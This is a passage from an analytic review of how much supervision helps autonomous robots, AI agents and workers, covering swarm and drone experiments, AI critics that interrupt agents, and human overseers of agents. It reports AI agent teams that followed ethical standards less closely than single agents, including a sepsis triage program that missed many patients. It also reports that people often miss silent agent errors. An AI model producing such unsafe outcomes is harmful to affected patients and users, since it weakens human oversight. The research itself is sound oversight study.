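The joystick gives participants direct control of the helper, while the commands give them less direct control because software works out the helper's path. The software repeatedly draws a boundary around the flock and keeps the helper's targets outside it, whereas participants with the joystick could scatter the flock by steering into it. For "drive", the software places the helper on the side of the flock away from the pen. Poor herding rules in the software might have reversed the result.

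Yadav and colleagues expected the commands to help most with a loose flock, which breaks up easily. Participants penned fewer animals from loose flocks, but the advantage of the commands didn't differ significantly between loose and tight flocks (*p* = 0.13). The better form of control therefore stayed the same when the task became harder. But the experiment compared only two forms, so it could have missed a smaller shift in the best level.

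When asked for their ideal controls, 14 of the 24 participants suggested a combination in which they could give commands and take over the helper when necessary. One liked the commands but wanted to adjust how closely the helper circled the flock. Yadav and colleagues didn't test a combination of commands and takeover, which would give people a level of influence between the commands and the joystick. They also didn't test a helper that herds without any human input. Adding both conditions to the same herding task could show whether performance peaks between no control and full control.

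## Experiments on supervisors of several vehicles: workload and frequency of intervention

Unlike a swarm, vehicles that work independently don't need time to regroup after each command, but their supervisor still has to divide attention among them. Experiments with such vehicles therefore test whether the supervisor's own limits can produce an inverted U.

### How many robots one person can manage

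The number of robots that one operator can manage is called the fan-out. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich and give it as

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*.

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long each contact with the operator takes.

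Suppose a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and each contact takes 10 seconds. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to contact five others, so the fan-out is (50 + 10)/10 = 6. In practice the operator also has to work out which robot to help next. If that takes 5 seconds, each contact uses 15 seconds of a 60-second cycle, and the operator can manage only four robots.

The formula gives a limit on team size but doesn't predict what happens beyond it. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had 16 people supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute mission, the robots fetched tokens from a building laid out as a maze. The operator chose the robots' destinations, corrected their routes and helped them pick up each token by finding a city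 on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining video. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

The number of tokens peaked at about six robots, while the number of lost robots rose with every increase in team size. The score was therefore highest with four to six robots. A similar experiment with 12 people found the same trend.

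Operators did worse with eight robots than with six, largely because they tried to use all eight. On average they sent more than six into the building in the first minute. In the last minute they had to order robots out carrying nothing, and some didn't get out in time. They could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two robots outside, but only three of the 16 operators did. A simple rule about how many robots to send in might prevent the drop in score.

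### Prompting operators to replan

Changing the team size changes both the operator's workload and the number of robots doing the work. Researchers at MIT avoided this confound by keeping the team the same and varying how often software asked the operator to reconsider the plan. The simulated team of two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by bidding for them. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, identified targets and approved every weapon launch.

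Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Each of the 31 participants had three ten-minute sessions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When the software had a better plan ready, a button lit up and a sound alerted the operator, who could accept, change or reject the plan.

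Operators could also replan without a prompt. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly increased their workload and got worse performance from the vehicles. The extra replanning may not have caused this, because the operators chose how often to replan. Operators with a negative attitude to unmanned aircraft also tended to perform poorly, and those who played video games cooperated more with the software.

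Only nine participants followed the prompts consistently, and Cummings, How and colleagues analysed those nine separately in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. In a second experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial for setting the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turning the prompts off. Their 15-minute sessions started at the same three intervals as before.

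| Measure | Fixed interval (the nine who followed the prompts) | Adjustable interval (29 people, by starting interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Worst at 30 s; similar at 45 s and 120 s | No significant difference |
| Targets found | Worst at 30 s; similar at 45 s and 120 s | Worst at 30 s |
| Time targets were tracked | – | Worst at 30 s |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference | Most at 45 s |

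In the first experiment, performance stayed level as the interval between prompts shortened from 120 seconds to 45, then fell at 30. The fall is uncertain. The nine operators found fewer targets at 30 seconds than at 120 (*p* = 0.046), but an overall test of the interval's effect, which included a comparison operator, was not significant (*p* = 0.63).

The experiment compared nine participants with one person who accepted every plan and never asked for an extra search, roughly as a reviewer with severe approval fatigue would. The participants changed about 30% of the plans and found more targets than that person at every interval, by more than 20% and in one case by up to 50%. They did not destroy more hostile targets than that person did, a task that followed fixed rules once the operator had identified the target.

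This supports the claim that some influence is better than almost none, at least for searching. But the result probably overstates the gain. The nine were significantly better than the other 22 participants, so Cummings and colleagues were comparing the software with the best third of their operators.

The obedient operator also helps to explain why frequent replanning hurt performance. This person answered each prompt in about half a second and could hardly have been overloaded, yet the vehicles still searched more ground when the interval between prompts was longer. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the vehicles received new tasks, such as tracking, only when the operator replanned, so a longer interval left them more time to search. The nine participants weren't overloaded either, since they were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research had found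 that performance can drop significantly. At least some of the harm from frequent replanning therefore came from the vehicles' schedule rather than the operator's workload.

In the second experiment, participants used the dial in 54 of 87 sessions but tended to stay near the interval they started with. They were worst at finding and tracking targets in sessions that started at 30 seconds. But the starting interval made no significant difference to how often they replanned (*p* = 0.47), so more frequent intervention is unlikely to explain the poor results. The prompts themselves may have hurt performance by drawing participants away from other work. If so, the experiment provides evidence about interrupting the supervisor but little about how often the supervisor should interrupt the vehicles.

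Only the number of hostile targets destroyed peaked at the middle interval. The three starting intervals differed significantly, but Clare and colleagues do not report separate tests of 45 seconds against each of the others. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a conference paper on the adjustable prompts, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well, so the best frequency depends on how much a commander values each.

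### Too much to do and too little

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a chapter by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes evidence of overload from an accident and an experiment. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored information that didn't fit them. In the experiment, people supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles and did significantly worse with 16, at both a slow and a fast pace.

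The missile experiment found only that performance fell as workload rose. The chapter nevertheless presents this result as an example of the Yerkes–Dodson law, beside a curve that replaces arousal with workload. To show the rising side of the curve as well, the researchers would have needed a condition with fewer than eight missiles in which operators did worse than with eight.

The Patriot air-defence system is a possible example of too little involvement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within about 15 seconds. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 within two weeks in 2003, and the US Army later acknowledged that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. They may have stopped paying attention because the system did nearly everything. But 15 seconds is very little time to recognise a false target, so the accidents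 could also be examples of overload.

In the replanning experiments, the evidence for boredom is indirect. Operators who started with a prompt every 120 seconds tended to shorten the interval, which gave them more work. Clare and colleagues suggest that these operators were bored, but the operators found about as many targets as those who started with a prompt every 45 seconds. The sessions, at 10 or 15 minutes, were also too short to reproduce a quiet shift. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) is about operators of networked vehicles who have little to do for a long time.

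If performance falls when workload is either too low or too high, a manager who sees an operator's results get worse can't tell from the results alone whether to take work away or add some. Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* to explain why their software measures workload as well as performance. The software moves surveillance work between operators based on questionnaires, physiological signals and behaviour. To train it, they assumed that performance follows a bell curve with its peak at a moderate workload, and they tested it with 32 people. The trial can show whether the software is useful, but the peak is an assumption, like the one in Turan's fatigue formula.

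### One person and about 100 robots

An operator with a fan-out of six could supervise more than a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, because the limit would then apply to the number of groups. If the operator in the earlier example gives each 10-second order to a group of 20 robots, and each group can work alone for 50 seconds, the same formula allows six groups, or 120 robots.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether one person could supervise many vehicles in mock towns. In the final exercise, in November 2021, one person controlled 174 aerial and ground vehicles using the system that Taranta and colleagues describe. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the commanders of another team at the same exercise. That team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones on most of the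 main days.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software could choose which vehicles to use, and each vehicle planned its own route. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. Other people served as safety spotters, changed batteries and revived vehicles disabled by simulated enemies, so the commander didn't run the whole operation alone.

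Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mostly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) were above the overload threshold and none were below the underload threshold. The commanders completed their missions, which is strong evidence that an expert can do the task. However, there were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system.

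The finding of no underload is less convincing. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an existing model for visual workload. An average can't show moments when the commander had nothing to look at, or far too much.

Commanders usually let vehicles that block one another sort out the problem themselves. During a shift in front of visitors on 16 November, the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. Some of the overload may therefore have come from intervening when waiting would have been enough, a practical parallel to neglect benevolence. But the commander had also launched nearly every vehicle at once and reported very high stress, which affects heart rate. Adams and colleagues didn't test whether the early intervention helped or harmed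 the mission.

### When the swarm changes size

The number of vehicles changes during a mission as they break down, run out of power and rejoin, so a supervisor's workload may depend on the recent number as well as the current one. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

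The first experiment, with 16 people, used nine swarm sizes from 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by two or not at all between clips. Compared with when the number hadn't changed, participants rated their workload the same or lower after an increase and the same or higher after a decrease. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change.

In the second experiment, 18 people supervised 8 to 24 drones. Workload followed a similar pattern when the number of drones changed by four. When it changed by eight, the pattern disappeared, but accuracy now fell after drones were added and improved after they were removed. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental reset after a large change, and suggest adding drones gradually but removing them in larger steps.

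A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people who have just rated a clip may choose a similar number for the next one. A rating for ten drones would then be too low after a clip with eight and too high after a clip with twelve, even if the effort was the same. Hunt and colleagues also call the first experiment's results "modest but promising" and point out that software could do most of this monitoring in practice.

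If the effect is real, though, no single curve can relate swarm size to the operator's workload. Ten drones would be more demanding when the number is falling than when it is rising, and the best size for the operator could differ between the two cases.

### Does the operator's peak become the group's?

Of these experiments, only the one by Crandall and colleagues both compared at least four levels and found a peak in the group's performance. The replanning and missile experiments had three levels each. The field exercise had no planned levels, since the number of vehicles varied along with the weather, the mission and the commander. Hunt and colleagues used up to nine levels, but their participants couldn't influence the drones and so couldn't improve the group's performance.

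Even the peak that Crandall and colleagues found isn't a peak in supervisor influence. An eight-minute mission gives the operator at most 240 seconds for each of two robots, 120 for each of four, 80 for each of six and 60 for each of eight. Plotted against this attention per robot, the score peaks at 80 to 120 seconds and is lower at 240, because with two robots only two could carry tokens. Nothing in the experiment suggests that either robot would have done better with less help.

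The workload that is best for the operator also may not be best for the group. In the invented example below, the operator is bored with two robots and overloaded with eight. Each robot's output, as a share of its full output, equals the share of its requests that the operator handles in time.

| Robots | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled in time | 80% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Group's output (in fully productive robots) | 1.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

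Although the operator performs best with four robots, the group performs best with six, because the two extra robots add more output than the poorer supervision takes away. If the operator could handle 65% of requests with eight robots, the group's output would keep rising up to eight robots, where it would reach 5.2, although the operator's performance would still peak at four. The group does worse with eight robots than with six only if the operator handles less than 56% of requests with eight.

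The link is even weaker when vehicles can continue without the operator. In the MIT simulation, vehicles kept following the last approved plan and could swap tasks among themselves, so a short lapse of attention might do no harm. When only the operator can approve a weapon launch, the operator has much more effect on the result, so the group's performance will follow the operator's more closely.

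## Controlled tests of intervention in the work of AI agents

Researchers can stop an AI agent partway through a task, change something, and then run the same task again without the change, which they can rarely do with robots or employees. In most of these tests, though, the supervisor is another program, and it often oversees only one agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about human control of groups. They are most useful for showing when an intervention helps the agent and when it does harm.

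### When stepping in pays

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, weigh these two effects against each other. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail when nobody intervenes, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of the successes that it turns into failures. Intervention then changes the success rate by

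*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

so it pays only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

If 40% of runs would fail without intervention, and intervention rescues 30% of these but disrupts 25% of the others, the success rate gains 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points and loses 0.6 × 25 = 15, a net loss of 3 points. Intervention does harm here, even though it is more likely to rescue a failing run than to disrupt a good one, because there are more good runs. At these rates, it would raise the success rate only if more than about 45% of runs would otherwise fail.

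This calculation assumes that the supervisor intervenes in every run. A supervisor who can tell which runs are likely to fail can do better, and the result is then an inverted U. Suppose 100 runs fall into five groups of 20, with failure chances of 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and zero, so that 40% still fail on average. The table compares a supervisor who picks runs at random with one who starts with the riskiest group and works down.

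| Share of runs with an intervention | 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, riskiest runs first | 60.0 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Successes, runs picked at random | 60.0 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 57.0 |

The first supervisor gains by intervening in the two groups of runs whose chance of failure is above 45% and loses by intervening in the other three. The second loses a little with every intervention and should leave the agents alone. The peak therefore depends on the supervisor's ability to sort runs by their chance of failure, much as the peak in Turan's reviewer model depended on informative risk scores. It doesn't require a tired supervisor, because the interruptions themselves cause the harm.

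### Interventions that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues tested their condition with a critic, a small language model that estimates how likely an agent is to fail. The critic was accurate, rating a step in a failing run as riskier than a step in a successful run about 94% of the time. When it estimated the risk at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

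The researchers tested both kinds of intervention, with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, on agents built on three language models. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains research tasks that require tools such as a web browser, and ALFWorld contains chores in a simulated household.

| Test | Agent's model | Success without intervention | Success with the four versions of intervention |
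|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

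Intervention never raised success on the first two tests, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success by at least 25 points on each. For that model, disruptions outweighed rescues by 7.3 to 1. On ALFWorld, the agents nearly always failed, so intervention had little success to disrupt, and the best version for Qwen-3-8B added 2.8 points (*p* = 0.014). That was the best result of twelve comparisons, so the evidence for a benefit is weaker than the *p*-value suggests, and much weaker than the evidence for harm to MiniMax-M2.1.

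The researchers also tried simpler policies with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, and all scored below the 57% that the agent achieved alone. Intervening at a random 20% of steps gave 48.3%, and at a random 50% of steps 41.7%. This is a rare direct test of the intervention rate, because the researchers set the rate and the steps were chosen at random, so trouble couldn't have prompted the interventions. Performance fell as the rate rose, but a small peak could still lie between zero and 20%, where the researchers tried no random policy.

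Vasudev and colleagues varied the level of risk at which the critic stepped in, testing six settings from 0.4 to 0.9. Success was highest at 0.7, with 54%, and lower on both sides, but the agent did better with no supervision. A comparison of only the six settings might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that 0.7 was best. Even the ranking of the six is doubtful, since 100 questions are too few to separate scores that differ by a few points.

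Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. When an intervention undid its action, the agent often dropped that answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions. A rule that allowed intervention only after the fifth step scored 53%, about the same as the critic at its best setting. This resembles neglect benevolence in swarms, except that here the supervisor did best by never intervening.

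The rescue-and-disruption condition always holds for the runs used to calculate *r* and *d*, because it only counts the runs that changed. It is useful only if a small trial predicts later results. In a trial of 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervention should help when more than 82% of runs fail, and it did help a little on the full set of tasks. But with an 89% failure rate, one pass through 50 tasks yields only about five successes, so the disruption estimate is based on very few runs.

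Even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish the task twice and always choosing the better attempt would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. When a second attempt is practical, a supervisor may therefore do better by judging finished work than by interrupting work in progress. This doesn't work when actions have lasting effects, as they do for an agent that sends emails or makes payments.

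### Choosing the moment

In the invented example, the supervisor's best policy was to start with the riskiest runs, but only because every failing run had the same chance of rescue. If none of the 16 failures among the 20 riskiest runs could be rescued, intervening in those 20 runs would only disrupt one of the four successes.

Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' runs on ALFWorld to compare two ways of training a policy that decides when to intervene. The policy could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert program, or quit. They scored each policy by its regret, the average difference between the value of the best action and the value of the action it chose, where value includes a penalty for intervening. A policy trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51. Training the policy to predict the value of intervening reduced regret to 0.09, with the same inputs, learning method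 and kind of decision rule.

The failure score did badly because a high risk score didn't indicate whether to hand over or quit. Among the points with a score above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% and quitting at 48%. More accurate probabilities couldn't fix this. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a score based on the agent's confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions didn't improve because the cases stayed in the same order.

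The expert in the replays already knew how to solve the tasks, so the researchers also ran a live test on 300 new tasks with a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, as the helper. A policy trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The policy based on failure risk handed over 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The policies differed mainly in which tasks they handed over, and the experiment didn't vary the number of handovers separately. The results therefore aren't evidence that more intervention hurts, although a graph of success against the intervention rate would make them look that way.

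In another set of replays, intervening at every point tested gave a regret of 0.26, slightly lower than the 0.29 of the risk-based policy, while the policy trained on interventions reached 0.09. Constant intervention was not the worst option here, where a capable expert took over the run. Vasudev and colleagues' agents received only a warning or a second try, which is less likely to rescue a failing run. The gains from better timing also depended on the task, and were small on two reasoning tests, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

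Supervisors may also differ in how readily they step in. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models teach a weaker model as it solved mathematics problems, debugged code and answered brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. The four teacher models interrupted 90% of the time, on average after only 18% of the reasoning. Two of them interrupted on at least 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

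For comparison, 50 people each took the teacher's role on six brain teasers, half with the reasoning revealed bit by bit and half with all of it visible from the start. The language models stepped in earlier and more often than people and tended to give the whole solution where people gave hints. Results from supervisor programs may therefore exaggerate the harm a more patient human supervisor would do.

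In this experiment, though, frequent intervention did little immediate harm. About 25.5% of interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. The student failed 57% of the problems alone, so there were more wrong answers to fix than right ones to spoil. When the teachers could see the full reasoning and knew whether the answer was right, they interrupted only 54% of the time, and 1.2% of interruptions did harm. But the overall gain hardly changed, at about 18 percentage points for the hasty teachers and 16 for the informed ones. These figures are the net gain per interruption multiplied by the share of problems with an interruption.

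The hasty teachers' help didn't reliably improve the student's answers to new problems that needed the same skill. A supervisor who cares about the next task as well as the current one may therefore want to intervene less, even when each intervention raises the current score.

### Supervisors of agent teams

Experiments with teams bear more directly on the inverted-U claim, although few of them vary the amount of supervision. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a supervisor program to a team of AI agents that solves GAIA tasks. Simple rules trigger the supervisor when an agent's action produces an error, an agent repeats itself, or a tool returns a very long text. The supervisor can then approve what the agent is doing, give it a hint, replace the text with a cleaner version, or have another agent check the facts.

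The supervised team solved the same share of tasks, 50.91%, with 29.68% fewer tokens, the units of text that language model users pay for. It solved two more of the 26 hardest tasks and two fewer of the 86 of medium difficulty, so neither difference means much. Some supervision was better than none if performance includes cost. Lin and colleagues rejected constant supervision in advance as too expensive and didn't report a test of it, so we can't tell from their main comparison whether performance would fall again with more supervision.

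*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams could achieve more, but they followed ethical standards less closely, even though each agent used a model trained to behave well.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and tested remedies. In one of their tasks, a manager agent divided the work of writing a program among eight coder agents, all built on the same Claude model from Anthropic. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two conflicting goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In a test group of 100 patients, of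 whom 28 had sepsis, the budget covered treatment for only 14, and catching 95% of the cases would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, that share was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how much supervision a team would need on another.

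The researchers then added different kinds of control to the team and ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. The table shows the average gain in safety over the original team on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 13 (not significant) |
| Safety document from the manager | 15 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26 |
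| Safety lead and safety document | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The safety lead exercised direct control, with responsibility for the whole program and the ability to change any file. The document provided indirect control by setting safety requirements that every coder applied to its own part. Combining the two was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 it left an 8-point gap on the news task.

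Extra checking did much less. The researchers had the manager, other coders or separate reviewers check every coder's work, and told some reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder on the sepsis task to take responsibility for safety. In this team, who had responsibility and authority mattered more than how often one agent checked another.

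Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Controlling for the three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task and 76% of the safety lead's benefit. It removed only 6% of the document's benefit, so the document probably worked by making each coder more cautious. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

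The most heavily controlled team was the safest, which looks more like a rising curve than an inverted U. But the arrangements differ in kind, so they don't form a scale from little control to much. The ranking also depends on the measure. Catching more cases meant treating more patients, so judging the teams by cost would have nearly reversed their order. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) has a cleaner design for studying authority because it compares a flat and a hierarchical team that share every role and communication link.

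The right remedy also varies when agents work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four everyday situations in which users share a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For group food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering rescued more failed orders than running the task again did.

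### Team structure and team size

Some of the largest differences between teams of AI agents come from how the work is organised. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in phases solved 78% (18 of 23). Agents that work together tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early. The phased system explored alternatives first, then had a team check each promising answer.

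The phased system imposes more structure than the other two arrangements, but it also changes how widely the agents search and how carefully they check, so the result can't be attributed to control alone. In another test, Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task, further evidence that the optimum varies.

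Lattimer and colleagues also point out that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes. In the blended-judgement model, a supervisor who shares the agents' errors corrects little. A supervisor program built on the same model as its team may therefore add less than an equally accurate person, whose mistakes are more likely to differ from the team's.

The clearest report of an inverted U among AI agents is about group size. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, one to eight agents took turns discussing a question, usually for three rounds, and the first agent then wrote the answer. With large models, accuracy rose as agents were added, then fell past a certain number. With small models, no team size gave a lasting advantage over a single agent.

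More agents also produce a longer discussion, which might by itself confuse a language model. The researchers therefore padded the shorter discussions with neutral text to make them all the same length. In abstract algebra, one large model still scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers attribute the decline to difficulty coordinating, for example when agents repeat one another or follow conflicting lines of argument. Each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51.

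Nobody supervises the discussion, so this peak in group size doesn't show how much control is best for four agents. The only connection between group size and control is that a larger group may need more coordination, so the best level of control might rise with the number of agents. Researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment to find out.

### People who oversee agents

A human supervisor can correct a failing run only after noticing that something is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In the first, participants handled several tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Together, the person and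 agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass.

The participants had plenty of power to intervene, so a lack of authority doesn't explain the errors. The agent's record of its work was long and repetitive, and could be wrong. One participant accepted a report that the shopping cart held three items when it held only two.

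The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary of how its answer met the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

In the third study, a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It did not meaningfully change their accuracy, and it made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they suggest that faster supervision is not necessarily better.

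*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people six tasks each with an AI agent, in two rounds. Two tasks had a silent defect, two had a blatant one and two had none. Participants resolved the silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The researchers assigned the sets of tasks to the rounds at random, so the improvement probably reflects practice. Success varied even more between tasks, from 8% to 75%. People who often delegated work to AI were no more thorough or effective than the others.

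Three other user studies also vary something besides the amount of human influence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 people each make 12 decisions about whether to approve an agent's action, and varied the information on the screen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a form of indirect control, in which users write rules in advance for an agent that attempts 11 necessary actions and 7 that go too far. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people complete eight tasks on manipulative websites by themselves and eight while overseeing an agent. It compares only these two roles, so it can't show whether an intermediate level of control works best.

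The results on silent defects can still be applied to the rescue-and-disruption condition. Suppose that a person who checks an agent's work spoils 10% of the good runs by "correcting" things that were right. If the person rescues 28% of the failing runs, as participants did in the first round, checking every run raises the success rate only when more than 26% of runs would fail. At the second round's rescue rate of 51%, the threshold drops to 16%. Better detection therefore makes it worthwhile to check agents that fail less often. If agents become more reliable and people's checking doesn't improve, checking every run can go from raising the success rate to lowering it.

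## Monitoring and autonomy among human workers

A manager's employees are a group of autonomous agents who affect one another's work and often know things that the manager doesn't. Some claims about AI agents, such as the one in *The Intervention Penalty*, are based on a comparison with workplaces.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because employees react to being watched even if the supervisor never intervenes. Robots in a swarm carry on as before when a supervisor watches them through a camera without giving commands, but an employee under the same camera may work harder, take offence or hide a shortcut.

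Economists have usually expected monitoring to make people work harder, since it raises the risk of getting caught doing too little. Psychologists have described an opposite effect, crowding out, in which workers lose their own motivation because somebody controls or watches them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate loses initiative because he calculates that his effort will probably not matter, whereas crowding out requires only that a worker feel distrusted.

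Performance would follow an inverted U if light monitoring mostly disciplined workers and heavy monitoring mostly crowded out their motivation. A decline caused by lost motivation would be weak evidence about robots, since they have no motivation to lose. But a decline caused by interruptions, or by rules that don't fit the job, might also occur in robots.

### A minimum that backfires

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). Each worker received 120 points and decided how many to give up. The supervisor received two points for each point given up, so giving up points represented effort. Before the worker decided, the supervisor could either impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, or leave the choice free.

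| Minimum available to the supervisor | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points given up when the choice was free | 25.1 | 23.0 | 17.4 |
| Average points given up under the minimum | 12.2 | 17.5 | 25.4 |

Requiring workers to give at least 5 points halved the average amount they gave, and requiring at least 10 also lowered it. Most workers gave less when the supervisor imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20, however, workers gave more on average than they did with no minimum.

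An invented example shows why the size of the minimum matters. Suppose half the workers would freely give 40 points and the other half nothing, for an average of 20. Suppose also that any minimum offends the generous workers so much that they want to give only 20. With a minimum of 5, the generous half gives 20 and the selfish half gives 5, for an average of 12.5. The average rises to 15 with a minimum of 10, returns to 20 with a minimum of 20, and reaches 30 with a minimum of 30. The generous workers are equally offended each time, but a higher minimum forces the selfish workers to give more.

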